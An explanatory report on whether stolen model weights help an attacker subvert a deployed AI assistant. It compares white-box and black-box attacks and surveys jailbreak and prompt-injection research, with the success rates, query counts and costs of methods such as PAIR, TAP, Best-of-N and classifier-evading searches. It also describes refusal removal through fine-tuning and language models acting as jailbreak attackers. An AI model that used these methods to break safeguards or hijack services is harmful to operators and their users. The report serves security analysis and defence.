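# Stolen model weights versus black-box probing as a way to attack a deployed AI system

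## What is being compared, and why would a thief still attack the deployed system?

A large language model is a program that produces text a small piece at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the output becomes useful. A model has billions of them, according to the CBS News article *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, alter it and look inside it. The companies behind the strongest models mostly keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, so customers send text in and get text back.

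An attacker who wants to subvert someone else's model, for example to make a firm's assistant hand over a document or approve a payment, can prepare in two ways. One is to probe the service with ordinary customer access and keep whatever works. The other is to steal the weights, develop the attack on a private copy, and use only the finished attack on the service. Probing costs little and already succeeds often, so the question is how much the theft adds.

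*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American policy research organisation RAND, describes weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. It calls them a developer's "crown jewels" because they combine the results of the data, computing power and research behind a model. RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), contrasts weights with know-how, which sits in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Weights are a discrete digital object, so they are easier to lock up, but a single successful copy takes the whole model, though nothing that the owner built around it.

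### The parts of a deployed system

Customers rarely use a model on its own. An insurer's assistant, for example, might read claim letters, look up each customer's policy and pay small claims without a clerk. Besides the model, the assistant has a system prompt. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes the system prompt as plain-language instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's input to set out what the application is for. The assistant also fetches data while it works, in this case from the letters and the policy database, and calls software functions known as tools, one of which pays money. A model that works through a task by calling tools and reading the results is an agent.

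The provider usually adds protections around the model. Classifiers (separate models, or probes on the main model's internal state) flag or block harmful exchanges. Account monitoring lets the provider see who sent what and ban users. According to CBS News, Anthropic recently banned and reported accounts that had misused its Claude models, some in ways that could support biological weapons work, and it could do so partly because Claude runs on a closed system that the company oversees.

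The deployed system consists of the model, system prompt, classifiers, tools, data and monitoring. A thief who copies the weights file gets the model. Whether the thief also gets any of the other parts depends on where the owner stored them.

### What each kind of access allows

With black-box access, an attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, or see that the system blocked an input, then reword the input and try again. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes the usual conditions, in which the attacker sees only the returned text and has no access to the model's weights, internal state or log-probabilities (how likely the model rated each piece of text).

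Grey-box access adds some information from inside the model. NIST notes that services differ in how much they return, and that some include log-probabilities. An attacker can use these to tell when a failed attempt came close, which a bare refusal would not reveal.

White-box access means having the model's weights, which lets an attacker compute anything from them, including gradients. A gradient is a set of derivatives that estimate how a small change to each part of an input would shift the model's output. A white-box attacker can therefore calculate which edits look promising before trying any, while a black-box attacker has to try edits and observe the results.

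Definitions of "white-box" vary slightly, and the difference affects how weight thieves are classified. NIST reserves the term for attackers with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. It counts an attacker who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data as grey-box, which would describe most weight thieves. *ATLAS* (2026), the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, applies "white-box" to anyone with complete knowledge of the architecture, the parameters and the set of categories the model works with. MITRE's definition is more convenient for discussing stolen weights.

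Two recent papers on watermarking, which lets an owner recognise a stolen model by its behaviour, list what a thief can do. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) assumes a thief who can control how the model runs, inspect and modify its weights, retrain it on new data (fine-tuning), or train a second model to imitate it. *VertMark* (2026) separates that thief from an attacker who never gets the weights but sends queries to the service and trains a substitute on the answers. In both papers, the thief still lacks a secret that the owner keeps outside the model.

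Only some of these powers help the thief attack the deployed system. Retraining or editing the stolen copy has no effect on the insurer's assistant, which still runs the original weights. But the thief can also inspect the copy, compute gradients and test inputs on it, then use what they learn to make an input for the assistant. That input has to be something the assistant will read, such as a message, a letter or a web page.

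MITRE describes attacks optimised with full access to the target model as the most effective against it. It describes black-box attacks as generally less effective and needing more queries, though they require much less access. But both judgements are about predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast, and may not apply to models that write text.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

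A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse or its operator set it up to refuse. Suppose a bookshop's assistant has instructions never to reveal how a novel ends. If a customer asks it for discussion questions for a reading group that has finished the book, and the questions give the ending away, the request is a mild jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works for every topic the assistant is forbidden to discuss.

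A prompt injection is a set of instructions, hidden in material that a model reads, that makes the model act against its user or operator. Suppose the owner of a recipe site adds a line in tiny print telling any AI that summarises the page to end with praise for parsnips. A visitor who asks an assistant for the cooking time gets the answer, followed by praise for parsnips. According to NIST, this weakness arises because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, so text meant as data can work as a command.

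The two differ in who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. In an injection of the parsnip kind, which NIST calls indirect, the user may be the victim, and the attacker needs no account on the service, only a way to put text where the system will read it. For the insurer, a claim letter would do. (NIST also speaks of direct prompt injection, where the user types the overriding instructions, and that overlaps with jailbreaking.)

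### A thief who wants the model's abilities needs neither

MITRE's entry on jailbreaks also covers changing a model's weights so that it stops refusing, which requires no clever input. This method applies to models with published weights and to cases where an attacker has gained full access. A thief who can do this no longer has the most obvious reason to attack anyone's service, which is to get answers the model would otherwise refuse to give.

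Refusal is a trained behaviour stored in the model's weights, so a thief who has the weights can remove it, and doing so has become quick. In 2026 the Financial Times used a freely available tool to strip the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3, a model with public weights, in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware (republished in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*). The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused. The tool's author told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 such models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. Those are his own figures, but CBS News also found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the usual name for the procedure.

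This kind of result is not new. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B* reported that removing the safety training from an earlier Meta model cost under $200 and took a single graphics processor. According to *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, which the research group FAR.AI published so that others could measure the effect, minimal retraining or direct manipulation of the values a model computes as it runs can often remove refusals.

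Even when a model's weights are public, jailbreaking it through conversation can take longer than modifying the weights. CBS News reports that researchers at the security firm Mindgard spent a week jailbreaking Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, through its instructions and conversation. The comparison with ten minutes is loose, since the models differ and Mindgard went on to have the jailbroken model build itself a less restricted assistant. Still, someone who has the weights has little reason to choose persuasion.

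A thief also escapes the external protections, since a stolen copy can run without the owner's classifiers and no provider is monitoring its use. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that such safeguards are "effectively meaningless" on an open-weight model. He was talking about models that developers release on purpose, and the tests above also used such models. But the method needs only the weights, so it should also work on a stolen closed model, though perhaps at greater expense if the model is very large.

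Removing a model's refusals can only expose what the model learned in training. For this reason, OpenAI filtered dangerous material out of the training data for its open GPT-OSS models. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times he doubted that such filtering makes a model safe, since it may leave the model with too little knowledge to recognize a malicious purpose.

### What only the deployed system has

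So a thief who wants malware, or answers about poisons, can stop once the copy is running. To go on and attack the victim's service, the thief must want something that the service has and the copy lacks. NIST sorts attackers' goals for generative AI into four kinds, and in the insurer's case they divide like this:

| Goal, in NIST's terms | At the insurer | Does a copy with its refusals removed suffice? |
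|---|---|---|
| Misuse enablement | Getting forbidden help out of the underlying model | Yes |
| Privacy compromise | Reading other customers' policies | No, the policies are in the insurer's database |
| Integrity violation | Getting a false claim paid | No, the copy cannot pay anyone |
| Availability breakdown | Making the assistant unusable for other customers | No |

The privacy row needs a qualification, because NIST's privacy category covers both the private data a system consults and information about the model itself, such as its training data or architecture. A thief can learn the architecture from the copy and may be able to extract training text that the model memorised, but the copy contains nothing the insurer's customers wrote last week.

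Tools and permissions explain the payment, but a deployed system can also be worth attacking for its role in a decision, even if it has no tools or secrets. If a model ranks job applicants or sorts incoming reports for an intelligence analyst, its output matters because somebody acts on it. NIST notes that attackers can exploit the trust people place in such systems. A thief can make the stolen copy rank applicants in any order, but that doesn't affect who is hired, because the employer acts on the deployed system's rankings.

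Attacking a deployed system is an unusual reason to steal a model's weights. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists other reasons, including stripping the guardrails for misuse, selling the model to other states, using it before its public release, publishing it out of conviction, and even a model stealing itself. It does not mention attacking the victim's own service. Banerjee calls the post hastily written, so the omission is weak evidence, but in all the reasons he does give, the copy itself is the goal, whereas someone attacking a deployed system wants the copy to help with the attack.

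The theft and the attack may also have different victims. The insurer probably rents its model, so a thief could steal the weights from the developer and use them to attack the insurer or any other firm that builds on the same model. MITRE notes a related problem with ordinary access, which is that many systems rely on the same few models and therefore share the same weaknesses.

### Reading the jailbreak figures

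Most published research on jailbreaks measures success at the goal in the table's top row. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a typical example, covers seven open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, accessed only through text, with 50 trials for each combination of model and attack type. A trial succeeds if a content judge labels the response harmful or partly harmful.

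That is a sensible test of whether a model can produce text it should withhold, but a success rate for harmful text can be too high or too low as a guide to hijacking a system like the insurer's. The study counts a partly harmful answer as a success, whereas the insurer either pays the claim or does not. The attacker in the study wants the model to break a rule that its safety training covers, but approving a claim is the assistant's ordinary work, so safety training may not prevent it. The insurer may also have a payment limit or a human check that stops a fooled model from doing damage, and the study tested models without either.

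An attack success rate can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of target requests that succeed within some number of attempts, and the two can differ greatly. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

An attack success rate depends on both the attacker and the target. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, the attacks came from an open-weight language model with its refusals removed, and the team replaced it with a newer one between rounds. According to the paper, this means its comparison of Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 is not clean.

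### What MITRE describes, and the two views of it

In ATLAS, under "Full AI Model Access", MITRE writes that adversaries may take the model away to craft adversarial inputs and verify attacks offline, "where it is hard to detect their behavior". According to the entry on verifying attacks, checking an attack beforehand gives adversaries confidence that it works and lets them use it later at a time they choose. They can also check an attack once and use it against many devices that run copies of the same model. According to the same entry, an attacker without a copy can verify an attack through the ordinary service, which may also be hard to detect if it takes few queries.

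One ATLAS case covers the whole sequence from theft to attack. Prompt Risk DB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, a third-party copy of the case, describes a red team, a group that plays the attacker to test defences. The team entered a network with a valid account and copied out the model file and the training data. It prepared its inputs offline, then verified the attack on the target model through an exposed interface. A weight thief can't count on getting the training data too, and the term "evasive" data suggests that the target was a classifier, not a chat model. MITRE marks full model access "Demonstrated", one step below the "Realized" that it gives to jailbreaks and to ordinary access through a provider's interface.

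Stealing the weights arguably adds little, because outsiders already do well without them. If an attacker can break a system with a customer account and some patience, they don't need a copy of the model. An attacker who wants gradients can compute them on a public model, since NIST notes that some attacks found on open-weight models transfer to closed ones. The stolen copy also lacks the system prompt, classifiers, tools and data, so an attack perfected on it may fail on the real service. The attacker may still have to test it there, where their activity is monitored. A group able to break into a leading AI developer could perhaps break into the insurer instead and take the policy database directly.

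The opposing case rests on stealth, reliability and rare exploits. Testing on a private copy triggers no flags or account bans, so the victim may see nothing until the real attack. The thief can run one input thousands of times under varied conditions and learn roughly how often it fails before using what may be their only chance. Gradients, a view of the model's internals and unlimited trials might also expose failures too rare for an outsider to find before running out of money or accounts. These advantages matter little to someone who wants harmful text and can try again tomorrow, but they could matter a lot to someone who needs a closely watched system to take a particular action on a particular day.

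## How often do attacks without the weights succeed?

The argument that stealing the weights adds little depends on how well attackers do without them. Published success rates for black-box attacks range from 0% to over 90%, depending on the model, the number of attempts and what the researchers count as success. The best-known figures date from 2023 and 2024 and describe models that their makers have since replaced, but the methods are still in use. In the 2026 red-team study of Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, a second language model wrote the attacks, as in a 2023 method described below.

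### Jailbreaks that people write

The simplest attack is to reword a forbidden request until the model answers it. The attacker may present the request as fiction or a hypothetical, ask the model to play a character with no rules, claim to cancel its instructions, or disguise the words. A wording that works can then circulate as a template into which anyone can insert their own request.

Niloy and Rahaman, whose test of seven small open-weight models appeared in the previous section, compared these approaches with direct requests. Direct requests drew harmful or partly harmful answers 7.7% of the time, role-play 14.0%, hypothetical framing 53.4% and disguised wording 62.3%. The rate across all prompts was 29.1%, or 2.6% counting only fully harmful answers. A language model judged the answers, and the researchers have not yet validated its judgements against human ones. In a preliminary check,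 a non-expert reader found much less harm than the model did.

They also tried a cruder judge, which searched for stock refusal phrases and counted nearly any reply without one as a success. It matched only straight apostrophes, so at least 80 of its 472 "successes" were refusals containing curly ones. Llama 3.1 looked more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 3 under this judge (40.8% against 16.8%), but the two were almost level under the other.

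Ready-made jailbreak templates do poorly against well-defended models. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) tried ten popular templates from a public website with 100 harmful requests on seven models. The templates worked 56% of the time on average against Vicuna, an open-weight model, but 3% of the time against GPT-4 and never against the two Claude models. One likely reason is that developers can find the same public templates and train their models against them. These averages are weak evidence of how often an expert would succeed by writing a new jailbreak for one particular model, as Mindgard's researchers did in their week with Kimi 2.6.

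### Letting a second model write the attack

Chao and colleagues' method, PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), uses a language model instead of a person to write jailbreak prompts. This attacker model is given a forbidden request and instructed to get the target to answer it. It writes a prompt, the target replies, and a third model judges whether the reply is a jailbreak. If not, the attacker model receives its prompt, the reply and the verdict, and writes a new prompt. The target receives each prompt without the earlier ones. The method uses only the target's text replies, so ordinary customer access is enough.

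The researchers allowed at most 90 prompts per request. The table shows the share of the 100 requests that PAIR got answered within that limit, next to the average for the human templates.

| Target | PAIR | Ten popular templates, average |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88% | 56% |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 3% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 0% |
| Claude 1 | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0% |

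PAIR succeeded more often than the templates on every model that either method could break, but success depended more on the target model than on the attack method. With the same attacker model and budget, PAIR succeeded on almost every test request against Vicuna and on none against Claude 2.

These figures are probably too low. Chao and colleagues compared six possible judges with the majority view of three human experts and chose one for its low rate of false alarms. It wrongly flagged 7% of harmless replies as jailbreaks, but missed 47% of the replies the experts considered jailbreaks. Niloy and Rahaman's main count errs on the high side, so their 29.1% and PAIR's 48% do not measure the same thing.

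*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis et al., 2023) extended PAIR with a method called TAP. At each step, the attacker model writes several variations of a prompt, and an evaluator model discards those that look unlikely to work. The rest go to the target, the evaluator scores the replies, and the best prompts become the starting points for the next round. On GPT-4, TAP succeeded with 90% of requests and sent an average of 28.8 prompts per request, while PAIR, the best earlier method, succeeded with 60%. On GPT-4o, a later model, TAP reached 94% and PAIR 78%.

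The researchers also tested TAP with parts removed. With only one variation per step, success on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Without the discarding step, success stayed within 12% of the full method, but the target received nearly twice as many prompts. An attacker who can test only a few prompts on the real service therefore benefits a lot from rejecting bad ones beforehand. TAP does this with an ordinary language model and no access to the target's weights.

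PAIR succeeded on 48% of requests to GPT-4 in its designers' test and 60% in Mehrotra and colleagues' test. The two groups used different requests and different judges, so the gap doesn't show whether GPT-4 had become easier to break. Most comparisons between papers have this problem, so differences within one paper are better evidence.

### Repeating a request with random changes

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced Best-of-N, an attack that needs no attacker model. It randomly changes the request, for example by altering capital letters or scrambling some of the spelling, while keeping it readable. It then sends the result, grades the reply, and repeats with new random changes until it gets a harmful reply or runs out of attempts. Unlike PAIR and TAP, it does not use earlier failures to improve later attempts.

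The method works because language models choose their words partly by chance and react to small differences in the input, so many attempts can produce even an unlikely reply. Without the random changes, sending the same request 500 times had a success rate 3.5 to 22 times lower on the three models compared.

"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" tested 159 harmful requests, and the researchers checked by hand every reply that an automated judge flagged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain words, 41% within 100 altered attempts per request, and 78% within 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share rose from 49% to 89% on GPT-4o and from 11% to 50% on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

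These figures are shares of requests, so 78% isn't the chance that a given prompt works. When the researchers resent prompts that had already succeeded, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer 46% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 15% of the time. An attacker with only one chance to get a prompt to the insurer's assistant would often fail, even with a prompt that had worked before.

The approach also works on images and speech. Within 7,200 attempts, GPT-4o answered 56% of requests that the researchers put into pictures as distorted text. An insurer that accepts photographs and voice messages gives such an attacker more ways to attack its system.

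#### The power law

Hughes and colleagues found that success grows with the number of attempts along a regular curve, which makes it possible to forecast a large attack from a small one. If N is the number of attempts per request and ASR the share of requests broken within N attempts, the curve is

−ln(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

The constant a reflects how hard the model is to break at the start, and b reflects how quickly repeated attempts raise the success rate. When the success rate is already high, the left side nearly equals the share of requests that still fail. Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the left side by 10^(−b).

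Two of the paper's measurements determine both constants for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The success rate was 41.19% after 100 attempts, so −ln(ASR) is 0.887. After 1,000 attempts, it was 62.70%, which gives 0.467. The second value is 0.526 times the first, so b is about 0.28 and a is about 3.2. Another tenfold increase in attempts should multiply 0.467 by 0.526 again, which gives 0.246, or a success rate of 78.2%. The measured rate after 10,000 attempts was 77.99%.

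That match is closer than usual. Hughes and colleagues fitted curves to the first 1,000 attempts to forecast the success rate after 10,000, and their forecasts for text were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. The forecasts tended to be too low for the models that were easiest to break.

With the same constants, the predicted success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet is about 88% after 100,000 attempts per request, and reaching 99% would take close to a billion. If the curve holds that far beyond the data, repeated attempts would succeed quickly on easy requests and very slowly on the rest.

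The curve flattens because easy requests succeed early and hard ones take many more attempts. Suppose one request succeeds in 10% of attempts and another in 0.01%. After 100 attempts, the first has almost certainly succeeded and the second has a 1% chance of having done so, so average success is about 50%. After 1,000 attempts, the average is only about 55%, because the second request still has less than a 10% chance. With many requests of very different difficulty, the average keeps rising slowly. Hughes and colleagues also found that requests that were hard to break on one model tended to be hard on others.

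Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the curve is not a true power law. He assumes each request has its own barrier and that these barriers follow a bell curve. In that case, extremely hard requests are rarer than a power law implies, and b slowly increases as attempts accumulate. He fitted five numbers per model to attacks with at most 100 variations of each request, then predicted the results for 10,000 variations. If he is right, the estimate of a billion attempts above is too high, and his model would also explain why the earlier forecasts were too low for easily broken models.

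Biroli tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. In most experiments he added noise to the numbers a model converts its input into, which requires white-box access, but he reports that the same structure appeared when he altered characters in the text. His work therefore supports the general shape of the curve better than any particular forecast for a large commercial model.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) examines what such a curve means for a real attacker. Suppose researchers record M attempts at a request, of which k succeed. The chance that N attempts drawn from that record include at least one success is exactly

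1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

where C(x, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from x. With 2 successes among 100 recorded attempts, for example, an attacker who makes 10 has about a 19% chance. But the formula describes an attacker only if the attempts really differ. If the prompt is always the same and the target always gives the same reply, ten attempts are worth no more than one. The paper names two things that can make them differ, which are randomness in how the attacker encodes the request and randomness in the target or its defences.

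Best-of-N relies mostly on random changes the attacker makes to the prompt. When Hughes and colleagues set the models to choose their words with almost no randomness, success fell by only 0.7% on Claude 3 Opus but by 27.7% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Making an assistant more predictable therefore gives limited protection against this attack.

The methods can also be combined. Hughes and colleagues put a long block of examples of a model complying with harmful requests before the altered request. This raised the success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet within 6,000 attempts from 74% to 89%. No ordinary customer sends thousands of garbled versions of one request, however, and the next section considers how many attempts a real service would allow.

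### When the target is more able than the attacker

Models have become much more capable since these tests, which affects both attack and defense. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran four attacks, including PAIR and TAP, on more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They first retrained the attacker models to remove their refusals, because models with safety training usually won't help attack other models. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and success as the share of 50 harmful requests that an attacker got the target to answer within 25 attempts.

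More able models were better attackers and also harder targets. Once a target scored higher than its attacker, success dropped quickly. The researchers describe the relationship with log-odds. A score p has log-odds of ln(p / (1 − p)), and the ability gap is the attacker's log-odds minus the target's. For the typical target,

log-odds of success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

If attacker and target score the same, the predicted success rate is 31%. An attacker that scores 85% against a target that scores 62% should succeed about 80% of the time. If the scores are reversed, the predicted rate is 5%. The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62%, lower than all of the newest closed models it faced.

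The researchers use this formula to forecast that human testers will also succeed less often. They assume that a human attacker scores 89.8%, which gives a predicted success rate of about 11% against a model that scores 95%. The forecast treats people like one of the four automated attacks, though the researchers acknowledge that people learn over time and reuse tricks that worked on earlier requests. A multiple-choice score is also a crude measure of skill at persuading a model. Attack success correlated more strongly with scores on the test's social science questions, such as psychology, than with scores on its science and mathematics questions.

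Safety training can make a model much harder to break than its test scores predict. This was true of four early Llama models, even against far more able attackers. Later Llama models were about as hard to break as their scores predicted, so a developer's effort on safety training matters as well as the model's ability.

Later in 2025, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver tested reasoning models as attackers in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*. A reasoning model works through a problem step by step before it replies, so it can plan a conversation in text that the target never sees. The researchers instructed four such models to jailbreak nine targets, with ten turns per conversation and no further help. They used 70 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if the reply received the highest possible harm score.

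The paper's headline success rate is 97.14%, and *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey that its authors have since updated, repeats it as the overall success rate. The number means that 68 of the 70 requests succeeded in at least one pairing. With four attackers and nine targets, each request had 36 chances. An attacker who wants to subvert one particular system gets only that system's row:

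| Target | Requests that at least one attacker model got fully answered |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 61% |
| o4-mini | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |

Even these rates combine the best results of four attackers. The 3% for Claude 4 Sonnet is 2 requests out of 70.

For comparison, Hagendorff and colleagues also sent the requests directly. DeepSeek-V3 gave fully harmful replies to about 4% of them, the highest rate of any target, so most of the successful attacks on it depended on the conversation. The most common tactics were flattery and rapport-building, followed by educational or research framing.

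Success rates varied as much between attackers as between targets. DeepSeek-R1 got the highest harm score from at least one target on 90% of requests, compared with 13% for Qwen3 235B. Qwen could plan, but it often lost track of its role and explained its strategy to the target or began to argue for safety itself. Even DeepSeek-R1 sometimes recognised that a jailbreak had succeeded and withdrew on ethical grounds, which an attacker model with its refusals removed would be less likely to do.

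The survey also describes a way around the ability gap. Researchers have used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, to train small models to find prompts that make a target behave in a chosen way. Some of these attackers had only a billion parameters but jailbroke much larger models. Panfilov and colleagues caution that attackers trained against one target often do badly against newer ones. An outsider may therefore have to repeat the training whenever the target changes.

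Stolen weights could close the ability gap, though none of these studies tested this. A thief could remove the copy's refusals and have it write the attacks, so the attacker would be exactly as able as the target. For a target that scores 85%, Panfilov and colleagues' formula then predicts 31% success, compared with 5% for the strongest attacker in their study. The advantage would shrink if a free open-weight model were nearly as able as the stolen one. An outsider may also be able to rent a strong attacker, since Hagendorff and colleagues got two closed models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 Mini, to write jailbreaks without retraining them.

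### From the model to the deployed system

Most of these figures come from tests of models without the protections that a company would add. Hughes and colleagues switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, reasoning that anyone who wanted to misuse the model would do the same. Someone who builds their own application on Gemini can turn the filter off, but a customer writing to the insurer's assistant cannot change the insurer's settings.

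Two tests on protected systems gave different results. Mehrotra and colleagues used TAP against models behind Llama Guard, a separate model that replaces harmful replies with a refusal. TAP still had a high success rate with fewer than 50 prompts per request. Hughes and colleagues used Best-of-N against Cygnet, a service from the security company Gray Swan that combines several defences. One of these is circuit breaking, which is supposed to interrupt a model as it begins to produce harmful text. Best-of-N succeeded on only 5% of requests with its usual set-up, but on 67% when the researchers wrote a system prompt designed to help the attack.

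Both Cygnet results come from black-box access, but the 67% required control of the system prompt, which the insurer's customers don't have. The 5% is probably the better guide to attacks on somebody else's deployed assistant. The successes at 67% were also often incomplete. In 90% of the replies that the judge marked as harmful, the circuit breaker cut in after some harmful information had come out, which would not be enough to get a claim paid.

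Newer systems have more layers of defense. According to OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), the two larger GPT-5.6 models have classifiers that read the model's internal activity and can stop an answer while the model is writing it. Other safeguards scan certain conversations and block unsafe replies, and automated checks look for suspicious patterns across many conversations. OpenAI also trains the models to refuse unsafe requests.

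OpenAI ran the card's jailbreak test on the model without the full set of production safeguards, using difficult multi-turn conversations that its own red team had developed. Such a test can show whether training has made a model refuse more often than its predecessor under the same attacks, but not how often an outsider would get through the whole service, where the classifiers should make success rarer. A high refusal rate also partly reflects how well the developer has learned to block the attacks on its own list. The test can't show how the model would handle an attack the red team had not thought of, and an outsider who finds one has no reason to tell the company.

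OpenAI also used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours, or about 80 years of computing on a single Nvidia A100 chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI says that it will keep searching after release, and that it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again. The search is weak evidence of what an outsider could do with a customer account, because OpenAI can run its own model as often as it likes without risking a ban.

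OpenAI's continuing repairs can hinder attackers with or without the weights. A jailbreak that works today may stop working once somebody reports it or OpenAI's own search finds it. A jailbreak developed on a stolen copy may also fail, because OpenAI may have changed the service since the theft.

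## How many queries do such attacks need, and what do rate limits and bans cost?

An attacker without the weights has to test each draft attack on a running service. Each test costs a little money, takes time and may get the account flagged. The attacker's query budget is the number of inputs they can send before cost, rate limits or a ban stops them. Published attacks have needed from about ten to 800,000 queries. The number tends to rise as the defences get stronger and the replies reveal less.

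### Counts for the main methods

PAIR and TAP need few queries. Both use a second model that reads the target's full replies and writes the jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues report that PAIR averaged 23.7 queries per success on GPT-4 and 10.0 on Vicuna, where a jailbreak took 34 seconds and cost less than three cents. Mehrotra and colleagues report that TAP's averages ranged from 11.8 queries per request on Vicuna to 116.2 on Claude 3 Opus. Putting the Llama Guard filter in front of GPT-4o raised TAP's average from 16.2 to 50.0.

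Averaging queries over successful attempts alone understates how many an attack needs. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (2024), which introduces a rival method, averages this way and notes that PAIR and TAP would need more queries if the count included failures. PAIR's published numbers are enough to make the correction. On GPT-4, it succeeded on 48 of 100 requests, using an average of 23.7 queries on each, or about 1,140 in total. It also used its full allowance of 90 queries on each of the 52 failures, which adds 4,680. The total comes to about 121 queries per success, five times the reported average. On Claude 1, where PAIR succeeded on only 3 requests, the same calculation raises the average from 13.7 queries per success to about 2,900.

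Best-of-N repeats a request with random changes and uses the replies only to check whether one is harmful. Hughes and colleagues spent $9 running it on GPT-4o with 100 attempts per request, and got harmful replies to about half the requests. On the Claude and GPT models, 53% to 71% of the successes within 10,000 attempts came in the first 100. Combined with the block of compliance examples, Best-of-N reached 74% success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 274 attempts per request, compared with 6,000 for Best-of-N alone.

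Some services return numbers such as token probabilities along with text, which gives attackers grey-box access. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) used these probabilities to make GPT-3.5 Turbo write exact harmful sentences. This is a stricter goal than getting some harmful reply, and closer to what an attacker needs from an assistant that pays claims. The attack succeeded on 79.6% of 574 sentences for at most ten cents each, and the whole set cost $80.

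The same researchers attacked OpenAI's moderation service, a free classifier that returned a score for each category of harm. Their search found one piece of text that, when added to 554 new harmful texts, got 99.2% of them past the classifier. Without the added text, about a third got through. The search took 2,000 requests of 32 texts each, so the classifier scored about 64,000 texts.

A provider can make such attacks more expensive by returning less information. OpenAI restricted the token probabilities available to customers in September 2023 and again in March 2024, and the March change blocked the shortcut that Hayase and colleagues had used. They reported that an attacker could still work out the probabilities in May 2024, but at a much higher cost.

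OpenAI's testing of GPT-5.6 shows how much extra feedback can help. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round, often within hours. Unlike real attackers, AISI's testers could read the written reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, the exact wording of its policy and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in.

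At the other extreme, a service may reveal only whether it blocked an input, which is a single bit of information. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) describes BPJ, an attack on classifiers that uses only that bit. BPJ needed by far the most queries in this comparison.

| Method | Feedback it uses | Target | Reported queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Text | GPT-4 | 23.7 per success (about 121 with failures included) |
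| TAP | Text | GPT-4o | 16.2 per request |
| TAP | Text | Claude 3 Opus | 116.2 per request |
| Best-of-N | Text | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 per request for 41% success, 10,000 for 78% |
| Hayase and colleagues | Token probabilities | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Reported as money, at most 10 cents per sentence for 80% success |
| Hayase and colleagues | Classifier scores | OpenAI's moderation service | 2,000 requests (64,000 texts) in total |
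| BPJ | Blocked or not | A simple classifier built on GPT-4.1 nano | 25,000 to 30,000 in total |
| BPJ | Blocked or not | Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | 660,000 in total |
| BPJ | Blocked or not | GPT-5's input classifier | 800,000 in total |

PAIR, TAP and Best-of-N start a new search for every request. The attack on the moderation service and BPJ each produce one piece of text that works on many requests, so the attacker needs to search only once. These two attacks suit someone who wants hundreds of forbidden answers, but are a poor choice for someone who wants the insurer's assistant to pay a single false claim.

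Having the weights doesn't reduce the number of trials. In Chao and colleagues' comparison, GCG, a gradient-based search that needs the weights, made about 256,000 trials per request. But the researchers ran those trials on their own copies of open models, so no provider was counting flagged queries.

### Boundary Point Jailbreaking

Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that Anthropic uses to screen exchanges with Claude. In an earlier public bounty programme that offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a version of the system, over more than 300,000 chat exchanges. Four participants got harmful answers to the eight target questions, and only one found a fully universal jailbreak.

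Automated attacks struggled because the classifiers blocked nearly every version they tried, which gave no hint of which version had come closest.

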